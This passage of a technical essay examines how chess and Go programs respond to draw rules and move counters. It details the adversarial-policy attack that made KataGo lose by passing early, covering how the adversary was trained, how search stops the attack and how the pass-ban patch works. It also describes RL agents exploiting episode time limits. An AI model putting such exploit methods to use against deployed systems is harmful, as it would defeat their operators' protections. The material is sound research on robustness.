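With v = 2, N = 200 and n = 80, the limit is 0.8. Without shrinking, the program would have no reason to concede anything until its search could reach the draw. The table uses N = 212 and gives the first counter value at which the program would favor a concession.

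| Cost of the concession | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 43 | 22 | 11 |
| 0.5 | not before the limit | 54 | 27 |
| 1.0 | not before the limit | not before the limit | 54 |

Small concessions therefore become attractive early, but the shrinking score alone never justifies giving up more than about 47% of it. A pawn move that loses nothing looks good almost at once. This could matter in a blocked position, because a program that uses up its safe pawn moves early has none left when the counter next gets high.

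The model leaves out look-ahead, which has the opposite effect. A line that waits and makes the concession on its last move ends with a newly reset counter, so it scores slightly better than a line that makes the same concession at once. A searching program may therefore keep planning the concession and putting it off. syzygy worried instead that a program slowly improving its position might rush because its score is falling. Nobody in the thread offered games to settle the question.

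Other programmers have taken different approaches. Hamster (2025), in *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?*, complained that engines show a large advantage in fortresses even with the counter at 80 or 90. Rasmus Althoff replied that his engine leaves the score alone for 40 single moves and then reduces it steadily towards 10% of its value at 100, which he called a matter of style more than strength. H. G. Muller said that, in his experience, making engines aware of the fifty-move rule had only lowered their ratings, because they made "silly sacrifices" to avoid the draw and often lost. His program Joker instead starts giving more credit for pawn advances after 50 quiet single moves. If that doesn't help, he thinks the program should give the lack of progress more weight than its own evaluation and accept the draw.

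### Stockfish against a fortress

Stockfish faced a fortress of this kind in an engine match against Leela on 8 April 2025. Stockfish was White and had a strong attack when Leela gave up its queen for a knight on move 47. As McShane explains, Stockfish's queen and rooks then had no way into Black's position. Stockfish moved them around for more than thirty moves. On move 83 it gave up a rook for a pawn, then pushed its f-pawn as far as f7, but still could not get in. The game ended in a draw after move 132.

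According to the moves Uski posted in *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0*, the counter was at 69 just before the sacrifice, with 31 single moves to go. If the version in this match used the same formula, shrinking had taken off about a third of the score. With the usual material values, that can't explain the sacrifice, because giving up a rook for a pawn loses four points, and at n = 69 the model accepts that loss only when v is above 12. In a locked position, though, the search may have put the rook's value much lower. The search may also have already reached the draw. A forum member who gave the position after move 80 to Stockfish 17.1 got a score of +1.03 from a search with a nominal depth of 52 single moves, well beyond the 31 that remained. These causes can't be separated without the program's log from the game.

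The sacrifice did not worsen Stockfish's result. Stockfish still had a queen against a bishop and a knight, so Leela had no real winning chances, and McShane calls the sacrifice the only try. Rybka's concession in Mexico City gave Zappa a chance to win, but Stockfish's sacrifice left the defender tied down. It is closer to the pawn moves Fritz made against Mackenzie, which only prolonged the game.

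Flohr ran a smaller test in *Does bounded rationality allow draw-traps against perfect-play-seeking agents?*, using a position with just five pieces. Black has an extra bishop, but its only pawn is stuck on h3 in front of a white pawn, and White's king sits safely in the corner. With the counter at zero, Stockfish 17.1 gave Black an advantage of only about half a pawn, much less than a bishop is normally worth. This suggests that the network had lowered the bishop's value before the counter had any effect. Flohr expected every engine to settle on a draw with the counter at 98, but he gave no figure. The case at 98 reveals little about the shrinking rule, since the search has to look only two single moves ahead to find the draw.

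### Whether waiting still costs engines points

No game from 2025 or 2026 has come to light in which a leading engine lost a drawn position because its opponent waited for it to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule. The documented cases from these years at worst involve missed wins. For example, two games in a major engine match that ended in January 2025 ended in fortresses with a queen against a rook, and My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) notes that Stockfish scored one of them as a win for a while. Stockfish still won the match, with 35 wins, 18 losses and 47 draws.

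The closest thing to evidence is a January 2026 post in Flohr's forum thread, where John Kominek claimed that recent versions of Stockfish beat very strong engines in semi-blocked positions by locking the board, waiting and then sacrificing something. He named no games. If he is right, the program that makes the concession benefits because its opponent defends badly once the position opens. Rybka's rule relied on the same outcome.

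The lack of losses is only modest evidence that the weakness is gone. Engines in a match don't look for an opponent's triggers, and few humans now have a reason to play hundreds of games to find them. Kominek thinks human players have run out of tricks against the best engines. In the same discussion, syzygy agrees that a person could set such a trap only by luck. He says Stockfish surely misjudges many positions, but nobody knows which ones or how to reach them. He makes an exception for a copy that runs on a single processor thread, without an opening book and with a fixed time per move. Such a copy plays almost the same way every time, so a patient opponent can search for one winning game with another engine's help and then repeat it.

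## Whether learned chess players react to move counts

Programmers wrote Rybka's draw score and Stockfish's shrinking evaluation, and anyone with the code can find both. A network trained by self-play could learn to avoid draws without any such line in its code, if avoiding them brought better results in training. The network would need to receive information about approaching draws, and that information would have to make a difference in its training games.

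### Draw information in the input

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the input of AlphaZero's chess network as a stack of 119 planes, each a grid the size of the board. Each of the last eight positions takes 14 planes, 12 for the locations of the pieces and two for repetitions. The remaining seven planes hold the player's colour, the castling rights, the total number of moves played and the fifty-move counter. The network can therefore respond differently to the same board at different move counts, but it has to learn from results whether and how to do so.

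People still chose the draw score, which is 0 in a training game, compared with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero's search also applies the rules of chess exactly, so it scores a line that ends in a draw as 0, whatever the network estimates.

According to Leela Chess Zero's description of its network, Leela uses the same scheme with 112 planes, one of which holds the fifty-move counter.

Both programs learned a slightly different rule from the one humans play under. In human games, play can continue until move 75 of the count if neither player claims the draw at fifty. Leela Chess Zero's *Draw in Chess. Some odd cases* explains that engines can't make claims, so by an old agreement their games end automatically at fifty. A network trained this way never has to choose a move once the counter reaches 100 single moves (fifty per side). If the software allowed it, a human opponent could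 let the counter go that high by not claiming the draw, but no published test shows how a network would respond.

### The cap on game length

Silver and colleagues added another way to draw in AlphaZero's chess and shogi games by stopping any game that exceeded a maximum number of steps and scoring it as a draw. They based the maximum on the typical length of a game, but their paper doesn't give the number. They also stopped overlong Go games, but scored them under the Tromp-Taylor rules.

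This cap could teach the network something false about ordinary chess. If a player is a rook ahead just before the cap, the game will still count as a draw, so the correct estimate in training is close to 0. Because the total number of moves is part of the input, the network can learn to lower its estimate as the cap approaches. In a later match without a cap, the same position would be an easy win, but the network might still score it as nearly drawn and fail to avoid a repetition. A losing opponent could try to trigger this error by dragging the game out.

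Nobody appears to have tested whether learned chess players react to move counts, and few opponents could last long enough to try. The longest of the ten games against Stockfish printed in the paper took 117 moves. The result would also depend on what share of training games reached the cap, since a network learns little about situations that are rare in its training games.

### Why hidden time limits cause mistakes

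In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) study how agents learn in episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. Their simplest example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and each further step there gives a reward of -1.

With a limit of five steps, the total reward depends on when the agent jumps:

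| Step of the jump | Total reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | −3 |
| 2 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 |
| never | 0 |

An agent that receives the remaining time can learn to wait four steps and then jump. Without that information, every step in A looks the same, including the one at which jumping is right, so the agent can only choose one probability of jumping and use it throughout. Any probability above zero gives a negative average here, so staying put is the best policy it can learn.

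The same confusion can affect a chess network that lacks the fifty-move counter. Suppose a position is worth 0.8 when the count is low and 0 when the draw is about to happen, and three-quarters of its appearances in training have a low count. The network learns the average, 0.6, which is too low early on and too high at the end. Suppose also that a pawn sacrifice would reset the counter and lead to a position worth 0.3. Near the end of the count, the network chooses a quiet move, which it scores at 0.6, and lets the draw happen unless the search corrects it. With the counter in its input, it could learn that the quiet move is worth 0 and give up the pawn. Without the counter, the program would therefore miss some wins, but it would also avoid the kind of concession that lost Rybka's games.

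An agent that does receive the time may take more risks near the end, and rightly so. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, a car is stuck in a slow queue on the way to an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1, which ends the episode. Take a car one place from the exit, and assume that in the remaining tenth of cases it stays where it is. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting 50%, so the car should overtake. With two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if necessary succeeds with probability

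0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90

while overtaking at once gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The best action changes because of the clock alone, and nobody has to write a rule for it.

Pardo and colleagues also tested a standard learning algorithm on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an input. The version with the time did significantly better on several tasks. On one task, a hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance but would have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued.

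For limits that exist only in training, "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" recommends treating the cut-off as an interruption and using the agent's estimate of the last state's value in place of a final result. A simulated one-legged robot trained this way in episodes of 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps. The nearest equivalent in AlphaZero would be to score a game stopped at the move limit by the network's estimate of its last position, say 0.9, instead of 0.

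### Trouble with Leela's counter

Early on, Leela's input included a count of moves without captures or pawn moves, but for a time the network could not use it properly. Leela Chess Zero's *training run reset* (2018), which announced a new training run that August, lists a fix for a "rule50 bug" and says that Leela will now be able to use this count. The developers also fixed a bug in how the program stored and reused network outputs. When two sequences of moves led to the same board, the program could reuse the output from one for the other, even though the network might have scored them differently because of their different histories.

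According to development notes from Leela Chess Zero, the counter ran from 0 to 99, while every other input plane contained only zeros and ones. A weight of 0.02 adds 0.02 to a sum when the input is 1 but 1.98 when it is 99, yet the average weights on the counter were much higher than those on the other planes. The developers could not explain this, and the difference in scale doesn't easily account for it, but they thought the counter was probably worth rescaling anyway. The large weights show that the counter could strongly affect the network's output, but not that it did so in a sensible direction.

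Comparing networks trained before and after the fix would not isolate the bug's effect, because the new run also changed the batch size, the rule for resigning and other settings. In a September 2018 forum post, Nay Lin Tun listed the bug among four handicaps of a Leela version then playing in a tournament and guessed that together they lowered its rating by about 100 points, but nobody separated out the bug's share.

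### Aimless play in won endings

Leela became notorious for playing won endings without any apparent plan. One user complained in *Leela endgame training?* that it moved aimlessly with a queen and only three pieces left on the board, even though it had access to tablebases (databases of solved endings). The user wondered whether the tablebase code was faulty.

Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess program OliThink, posted a longer example in the thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2018). In this game from May 2020, Leela played White and beat Stockfish 11 in 192 moves. Brausch considered the game won from move 40. On move 107 Leela pushed a pawn to a square where a bishop could take it. On move 135 it promoted another pawn to a rook, though a queen was available. On move 143 it moved that rook away from the knight it was guarding, and Black's king took the knight. This left Leela with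 a rook against a bare king, an ending that takes at most 16 moves with perfect play. Leela took 49 and gave checkmate with the counter at 97.

The training target explains much of this. A win counts as +1 however many moves it takes, so in a completely won position nearly every move has a value close to 1. Q in the search formula given earlier is then almost equal for all of these moves, and the policy's probabilities largely determine which ones get the visits. The policy in turn learns from searches that did not favor the faster win. AlphaZero's target does not discount later rewards, as many other learning systems do. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, a win in ten moves would be worth 0.90 and a win in fifty only 0.61. A resignation rule that ends lopsided training games early can worsen the problem.

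Leela's developers responded with a third output, the "moves left" head. Haque (2021) describes it as a prediction of how many single moves remain in the game. It uses the same main network as the policy and value outputs, so training can improve all three together. The prediction is learned, but a person still has to decide how far it should influence the choice of move. In a simplified version, which is not Leela's code, the search could rank moves in a winning position by

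Q − k × M

where M is the predicted number of moves left and k is a small constant. With k = 0.0001, a move with Q = 0.99 and M = 20 scores 0.988, and one with the same Q and M = 120 scores 0.978. The program takes the faster win. A quick but less certain win, with Q = 0.95 and M = 20, scores only 0.948, so the preference for speed rarely overrides the estimate of the result.

In reply to *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (123, 2020), Dietrich Kappe mentioned the moves-left output and two cruder alternatives. One was to add small bonuses for extra material and pawn advances, as he had done in a patch for an older version. The other was to switch to a conventional engine late in the game, as Scorpio does when nine pieces and pawns remain. This switch is a fallback rule that an opponent can trigger by trading pieces, though that helps the opponent only if the conventional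 engine plays those endings worse than the learned player. Kappe thought Leela's endgame results were already quite good and the problem was mostly cosmetic.

### Looking for a learned concession

A network with a working counter could learn Rybka's behaviour without inheriting its draw score. Write V(b, n) for the network's estimate of board b with the counter at n. A quiet move leads to a board b₁ and raises the counter by one, while a concession leads to a worse board b₂ and resets it. The program prefers the concession when

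V(b₂, 0) > V(b₁, n + 1)

If the network's estimates are right, this is good play.

Self-play also corrects some of the errors that made the rule dangerous for Rybka. If both copies shuffle their pieces in a fortress and the game ends in a draw, training lowers the estimate for that position, a correction that a hand-written material count doesn't get. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, shows a network finding the only move that reaches a fortress and scoring the position as drawn. This is a single position chosen for display, so it shows that a network can recognise a fortress but not how often it does. An opponent would look for fortresses that rarely arise in self-play.

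No documented game shows Leela giving up material because the counter was nearly full. In Brausch's game, the counter was still low when Leela gave away the pawn (at 11) and abandoned the knight (at 15). Brausch remarked that Leela gives up pieces for nothing and plays well only when the fifty-move rule is close to applying. If he is right, Leela reacts to a high count by playing more carefully.

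Leela's scores offer some support for this. The table covers the rook ending, in which the material did not change, and shows the counter just before Leela's move, in single moves.

| Move | Counter | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 0 | +69.56 |
| 150 | 12 | +32.86 |
| 160 | 32 | +19.60 |
| 170 | 52 | +13.15 |
| 180 | 72 | +10.13 |
| 183 | 78 | +6.95 |
| 186 | 84 | +128.00 |

The score fell by nine-tenths before it jumped at move 186, when the search had presumably found the checkmate. Early in the fall, at move 150, the draw was still 88 single moves away and Leela reported a search depth of 6, so the search can hardly have reached the draw. The lower estimate probably came from the network.

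But the move counter may not have caused the change in Leela's score. Leela's king wandered across the board during these moves, and the network may have rated some of the positions lower. Near a certain win, a small change in the expected result can also produce a large change in a score expressed in pawns. A controlled comparison would give the same network the same board with different move counts. No such comparison seems to have been published for Leela, so the best evidence remains one game and its owner's impression of others.

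A game from September 2018 suggests the opposite. A member of the same forum thread complained that Leela had failed to win an ending against the program Pedone. Another member checked the final phase in the tablebases and found it was a draw, but the first replied that Leela had been winning earlier and had traded pieces too soon. According to Nay Lin Tun, the version of Leela then playing had trained with the counter bug. The bug, generally weak endgame play, or both could explain the missed win.

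### A chess player without search or history

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built a chess player that chooses moves using only a neural network, without looking ahead. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the winning percentage of every legal move, allowing 50 milliseconds for each. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict those percentages. The largest has 270 million parameters. It scores every legal move and plays the one it scores highest. On the chess site Lichess, it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs.

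The network receives one position as a line of text, which includes the fifty-move counter and the move number but no earlier positions. It can therefore learn about the fifty-move rule, but it cannot detect whether a position has occurred before.

The team handled repetition with a fallback rule. If the network's next move would complete a threefold repetition, the program replaces that move's predicted percentage with 50%, the value of a draw. If the network gives the repeating move 70% and the next best move 52%, the program plays the next best move. That is the better choice if 52% is accurate, but if the resulting position is worth only 30%, the program has turned down a draw for a worse position, as Rybka did.

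An opponent could look for such a case by repeating moves in positions where the network overrates its second choice. Such a case would meet the earlier definition of an exploit, because without the rule the program would have repeated the position and drawn. Ruoss and colleagues report no such game, and nobody else seems to have demonstrated one.

The rule covers only the program's own next move, so the opponent can still complete the repetition. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the program can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one. A losing opponent might therefore force a draw with a series of checks, though the rule doesn't make this weakness of the program worse.

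In won positions, the network often delays winning, much as Leela did. Training sorted the winning percentages into 128 equal ranges, the highest of which begins at about 99.2%. By the formula the team used to convert Stockfish's scores, that corresponds to an advantage of about 13 pawns. Any larger advantage and any forced checkmate, whatever its length, fall into the same range. In one game, the smallest network had a checkmate in three moves but chose one in five. The network has no record of what it was doing, so its next move may not continue the same plan.

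A program can lose points by delaying a win. If each extra move has a 0.2% chance of throwing away the win, the total risk is about 4% over 20 moves and 26% over 150. Ruoss and colleagues say their program sometimes fails to take a nearly certain win, and warn that it might then draw or even lose.

Their remedy uses Stockfish to check the network's evaluation when it gives all of its top five moves more than 99%. If Stockfish agrees, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. An opponent gains nothing by triggering this rule, because doing so requires getting into a hopeless position and then facing a stronger player. The rule doesn't apply if the fifth move scores 98%, even though the network may still be switching among the other four without making progress.

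The rule affects what the rating measures, because Stockfish chose some of the winning moves. It may also be related to the gap between the two ratings. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans often resign in lost positions while programs play on, which gives the network more chances to waste a win. Their other explanations are that ratings from the two groups of players may be hard to compare, and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely.

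An opponent could probably exploit the program better through repeated play than through draws or won positions. On Lichess, the program varied its choices slightly during the first five moves to prevent simple exploits, then always played its top-scoring move. Ruoss and colleagues say they cannot rule out that opponents would find weaknesses by playing it many times. In Flohr's thread, John Kominek similarly expects engines that search only two single moves ahead to have exploitable weaknesses, because no network can hold all of chess knowledge within so short a search. A player with no search should be at least as vulnerable. Neither Kominek nor Ruoss and colleagues give a winning line against such a player. But an opponent could try the method syzygy described for a predictable copy of Stockfish, which is to find one winning game and repeat it, although the varied opening moves would make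 this harder.

### Learned, ignored or added by hand

The evidence is firmest for hand-written rules, because their developers published them. These rules include AlphaZero's draw value and game cap, the 50% rule and the handover to Stockfish. There are also clear cases of networks ignoring a draw rule because they lacked information. The transformer cannot detect repetition, and Leela's early networks could not properly use the counter. In both cases, the input is enough to explain the behaviour without assuming a learned preference for or against draws.

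It is plausible that learned chess players react to move counts, but this is poorly documented. Pardo and colleagues show in controlled experiments that agents change their behaviour near a time limit when their input includes the time, although they tested only small problems and simulated robots. The falling scores in Brausch's chess game are consistent with a similar reaction but don't establish it. A chess program might learn to give up material to avoid a draw, and an opponent might use this to win, but so far this is only a possibility.

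The transformer may also have learned a hand-written rule from Stockfish. By 2019, Stockfish was already reducing part of its score as the counter rose, and Stockfish 16 supplied the percentages the network learned to copy. Because the counter was in its input, the network could have learned some of that reduction, though human blitz games probably contain few positions with a high count to learn it from. If it did, the rule would be spread through the network's weights, and deleting it from Stockfish would not remove it from the network.

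## KataGo loses by passing too early

The chess evidence doesn't show whether self-play can teach a network a response that an opponent can trigger to its advantage, but Go provides a clear case. David Wu's free program KataGo, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat one fixed version of KataGo. Playing without search, that version lost 1,047 of 1,048 games, nearly always because it passed when ending the game meant losing.

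### How a few stones cancel territory

The games used Tromp-Taylor rules with one small change. These rules count every stone left on the board as alive, so an empty region that touches both colours counts for nobody. In these games, White also got 6.5 points of komi, a bonus for moving second.

Suppose a game stops after 150 moves without captures, so each side has 75 stones on the 361-point board. Black holds a corner with 15 stones and 40 empty points. Black's other 60 stones are scattered over the rest of the board, where White could capture them all. Every empty region outside the corner touches at least one of these 60 stones.

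| Method of counting | Black | White | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players, after removing dead stones | 55 | 312.5 | White wins by 257.5 |
| Tromp-Taylor | 115 | 81.5 | Black wins by 33.5 |

Human players would remove the 60 dead stones and give White everything outside the corner. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the 171 empty points outside the corner count for neither player, so White gets only its stones and komi. Both sides have the same number of stones, so Black needs only seven empty points of its own to overcome komi and win.

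White could cancel territory in the same way. In xutw21's Reddit thread about the attack, Adam Gleave pointed out that even one dead white stone in Black's corner would stop the corner from counting as territory, and White would then win by komi.

Under the modified rules, KataGo's software removes enemy stones from territory surrounded by pass-alive groups, which can't be captured even if their owner always passes. It does this before counting, so the owner doesn't have to capture the stones. This didn't help KataGo against the adversary because the groups around its territory were not pass-alive.

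Some Go players already knew of this danger. A post in the forum thread *Bug in KataGo 9x9* compares it to the human mistake of passing while a border is still open.

### The losing pass

In one game that Wang and colleagues show, KataGo played White and the adversary played Black. The adversary walled off the bottom-right corner and let KataGo take the rest of the board, where the adversary had only scattered weak stones. According to FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page by the research group behind the attack, KataGo could easily have captured most of these stones and won decisively. Instead it passed, the adversary passed in reply, which ended the game, and Black won on the count.

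A poster in the Online Go Server forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022) said such a game ends at around move 150. More than half of the board is still empty then, and the adversary has stray stones in much of KataGo's supposed territory.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 games to see what KataGo's network predicted. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the other three, in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's last move, the network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points when KataGo was about to lose by 86.3.

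The adversary's network, though much smaller than KataGo's, evaluated the same games accurately. It estimated its chance of winning at 98.6%, close to its actual success rate of 98.8%. Its mean squared error was 3.18, compared with 49,742 for KataGo, or typical errors of about 2 and 223 points respectively. A network can therefore learn to score these positions correctly.

KataGo lost these games because it passed, not because its position was weak. When the researchers barred it from passing while the outcome was still open, the same adversary lost all 1,600 games.

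The adversary that beat KataGo was a poor Go player. FAR AI's *Human games* lists two games in which Tony Wang, one of the paper's lead authors, beat it by 314.5 and 253.5 points. Those games took 428 and 473 moves, far more than the games KataGo lost by passing.

### Training an adversary against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a new network by having it play KataGo repeatedly, whereas in ordinary self-play both sides improve together. The new network learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. The researchers could query KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but the attack did not use the network's weights.

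The adversary also needed a different kind of search. An ordinary search assumes, in effect, that the opponent will find the best reply. The adversary's search instead samples moves from KataGo's own policy. Let V be the adversary's chance of winning. In a position p where KataGo is to move, the modified search works towards

V(p) = the sum of π(q) × V(q), over all positions q that one legal move can reach

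where π(q) is the probability that KataGo's policy gives to the move leading to q. Suppose KataGo's policy passes with probability 0.9, which loses, and otherwise plays a move that wins. The ordinary search gives the adversary a value of 0 and avoids the position. The modified search gives it 0.9 and heads straight for it. On its own turns, the adversary still searches much as AlphaZero does.

A network that starts with random weights loses nearly every game against a strong player, so it gets little information about what works. The adversary therefore started against a weaker version of KataGo, taken from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Whenever the adversary won more than half of its games, it moved on to a stronger version. It faced six versions in all, each playing without search.

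Training the adversary took about 92,000 games and the equivalent of 20.4 days of work on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. Training KataGo had taken at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary needed at most about 0.13% as much computation. Training rewarded the adversary only for winning, and the passing trick was the easiest way it found to win.

### What a little search does

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search still plays at about the level of a weak professional or one of Europe's top 100 players. This estimate is rough because it is based partly on ratings from an online server and partly on chains of results between programs.

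The adversary that had won every game when KataGo played without search won only 15.3% when KataGo used 8 visits per move. In these games, the adversary still modeled KataGo as playing straight from its policy. When it instead ran KataGo's 8-visit search at each of KataGo's turns, its win rate rose to 87.8%. The adversary's network was the same in both tests, and the only difference was how accurately it predicted KataGo's moves. Running KataGo's search multiplies the compute needed for the adversary's own search by KataGo's number of visits. Giving the original version more visits of its own did not help.

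At 16 visits, even the more accurate version of the adversary won only 8% of its games, and at 32 or more visits the adversary could not exploit KataGo.

A simplified example shows why a few visits matter so much. Suppose KataGo's network rates the pass so highly that the first five visits all go to lines that begin with it. Only the fifth tries a pass in reply, which ends the game and reveals that KataGo has lost. With a budget of 8 visits, three remain for other moves, so the pass still has the most visits and KataGo plays it. With a budget of 32, 27 remain, which is enough for another move to overtake the pass. The search can find the loss without evaluating territory, by trying two passes in a row and counting the board.

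Early versions of the paper claimed more. The workshop abstract *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* reports a win rate of over 80% against a KataGo with enough search to be nearly superhuman, while the abstract that xutw21 posted gives over 50%. A version quoted in the Online Go Server forum thread puts that amount of search at 64 visits.

Wu could not reproduce that part. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Adversarial policies beat professional level go ais* relayed his findings from a chat server for Go programmers. Wu found that the bare policy made the losing passes, but even a tiny amount of search stopped them. The commenter had the impression that Wu thought a bug in KataGo's code for playing matches against itself might explain the difference. The 2023 version of the paper puts the limit of the passing attack much lower, closer to what Wu saw. By the paper's estimates,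 KataGo would rank within the world's top 500 players with 8 visits and becomes superhuman only above 128 visits. The "superhuman" in the paper's title rests on a later attack that captures a large ring of KataGo's stones.

### Attacks that needed no training

The researchers also wrote four simple opponents by hand to see whether the adversary had found anything sophisticated. One played random legal moves. Another, called Edge, played random moves as close to the edge as it could, and a third worked inwards from the edge in a spiral. The last copied KataGo's moves in mirror image across a diagonal. All four were programmed to pass if KataGo passed and passing would win.

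The Edge script did best, winning 45% of its games as White against KataGo with no search. None of the scripts worked well when KataGo searched with at least 4 visits.

The wins usually came from komi, and the scripts almost never won as Black. Under the scoring rules, this is probably because random stones all over the board leave neither side with much territory, so the totals are close and White's 6.5 points can decide the game. The trained adversary also kept a corner free of enemy stones. It won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

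The version of KataGo from a quarter of the way through training handled these opponents much worse. Without search, it lost every game to Edge and to the player that moved at random, although it was otherwise a strong Go program. Further training removed much of this weakness, though nobody had set out to remove it.

People may have found similar tricks without these methods. In the Online Go Server thread, a former moderator recalled a cheat who used several accounts to provoke a bot into passing too early. A second person copied the trick, and the moderator shut down the related bots until their owner fixed the problem, which turned out to be fairly easy. The moderator withheld the technical details, so the cause may have differed from KataGo's.

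### The dispute over the rules

Many Go players thought the result was worthless. Under any rules people normally use, the stray stones are dead and KataGo has won by a huge margin. Several posters on Reddit argued that KataGo had passed correctly and the software had miscounted. A self-described 6-dan player called the paper an insult to the Go community and said they had never heard of the rules it used.

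KataGo was not playing by human rules in these matches, although the critics are right about human Go. Its network receives each game's rules as input, and its training included the rules used here. One of the paper's authors wrote on LessWrong that no area-scoring rules KataGo had ever supported would have given it the win in the published examples. Some objectors withdrew their objections after working through the definitions. One of them had argued that KataGo was being judged by rules it had not trained on, but after looking up what "pass-alive" means, he or she wrote that the weakness was real and surprising.

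Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player who later became one of the paper's authors, also changed his mind in public. He first suggested on Reddit that the attack was aimed more at the documentation of the rules than at the program. After a long exchange with Gleave about how KataGo scores games, he concluded that the attack involved more than that.

Only a minority of KataGo's training data used these rules. Wu estimated their share at a few per cent, or 10% to 20% counting games whose rules differed only in ways that don't matter here, such as whether they allowed self-capture. No other set of rules had a larger share. Even within that data, positions like those the adversary creates may have been rare, because an ordinary opponent doesn't scatter dozens of hopeless stones and then stop.

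Another objection was that KataGo passes early for the sake of human opponents, who dislike playing a program that captures every dead stone before passing. Its friendlyPassOk option makes it more likely to pass when simple tests suggest the game is nearly over. This option is a true fallback rule, and it could well have explained the losses.

Wang and colleagues had switched friendlyPassOk off. Most of their games ran through a KataGo command that plays one copy against another and doesn't support such options. The rest used a different interface with the options disabled. Gleave said on Reddit that turning friendlyPassOk off made KataGo harder to exploit, which suggests that the option would have made the losses worse, though he gave no figures. KataGo still passed too early without it, so the option cannot be the cause.

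In a more generous version of the politeness argument, ChristianKl suggested on LessWrong that KataGo had learned to behave as its human users want, even if that meant losing on a technicality. But KataGo has a separate option for polite passing, which users can turn on. Without it, KataGo's objective under these rules was to win the count, and it did keep playing when given a little search.

### Wu's assessment

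Wu commented in xutw21's thread as icosaplex, identifying himself as KataGo's primary author. He called the research good and interesting overall, but objected to describing KataGo with 64 visits as nearly superhuman. He wrote that the description might fit ordinary positions, but that there was no reason to expect such strength in positions so far from those in KataGo's training. He also noted that KataGo uses about 1,500 visits for the moves it learns from in self-play, and typically millions or tens of millions per move in serious competition.

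This is a fair limit on what the attack proves. Hardly anyone uses KataGo without search, and Gleave accepted that testing only the policy was a weakness of the work at that stage. He replied that some bots on a public Go server play without search and beat strong humans. He also thought that search might only hide the problem, since a program usually can't search to the end of the game and has to rely on its network at some point. The passing attack is weak evidence for this, because two passes end the game and a very short search can reach the result.

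Wu supported the broader finding with an example that needs no adversary. Several programs modelled on AlphaZero badly misjudged the "flying dagger", a complicated opening pattern with many unusual moves, because they had rarely explored it in self-play. An experienced human who had studied the lines could beat them there. KataGo avoids the problem only because Wu added training on variations that people had selected. In his view, AlphaZero's method gives superhuman play only in positions that resemble those from self-play.

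### Where the habit may have come from

Wang and colleagues conjecture that the early passes have the same explanation. KataGo's training rules may be a more specific cause. Dead enemy stones inside a player's territory don't matter if the walls around it are pass-alive, and capturing them gains nothing, but the same stones can cancel the whole territory if the walls are not quite pass-alive. The two cases can look much alike, and a network that had mostly seen the harmless one could learn to pass in both. Wu's exemption for pass-alive territory would then have helped to create the habit, although no line of code made KataGo pass. Nobody has tested this by training a copy without the exemption.

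Search during training may also have hidden the mistake. A Reddit commenter suggested that KataGo's search could refute the stray-stone strategy whenever it came up, so neither side in self-play would choose it and the policy network would see few examples. One of the paper's authors stressed that training makes the network imitate its own search, so in principle it learns to avoid these passes. The two claims are compatible because the network can only learn to imitate the search in positions that arise during training.

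KataGo appeared to follow a rule of passing when it was far ahead and the borders looked closed, but the limits of this behaviour were less definite than those of a written rule. As training continued, the adversary's win rate against the final KataGo network stayed near 100%, while its win rate against the earlier version fell to about 22%. An adversary trained against the earlier version likewise did better against that version. The two networks had the same general weakness, but different positions triggered it.

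Someone searching KataGo's code for dangerous rules would have found friendlyPassOk, but turning it off would not have fixed the problem. According to a later post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, KataGo's training eventually included positions from the ring-capturing attack, but none from the passing attack. FAR AI considers the passing attack easier to defend against.

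## A hand-written ban on passing and the positions that defeat it

Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo's early passes with a short piece of code that forbids most passes. The ban defeated the adversary that relied on them, but it gave KataGo a new weakness. An opponent can build a position in which KataGo would win by passing, but the ban forces it to make a losing move.

According to FAR AI, the researchers wrote the ban mainly to keep new adversaries from getting stuck on the passing trick, rather than to protect KataGo. They wanted training to find an attack that also worked against a program with search.

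### How the patch works

The patch acts after KataGo's tree search has finished and given every legal move, including the pass, a probability. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the code then does the following:

1. It finds KataGo's own pass-alive territory, using a function that KataGo already had.
2. It sets the probability of every move inside that territory to zero.
3. If any legal move remains outside the territory, it sets the probability of passing to zero as well.
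4. If no such move remains, it lets KataGo pass.

The second step is there because of the third. Once the code has ruled out a pass that the search rated far above the other moves, KataGo has to choose among moves with low ratings, and some of them fill in its own safe territory. Enough of these moves can use up a group's liberties, the empty points next to it. A group with no liberties is captured, and KataGo loses the territory too.

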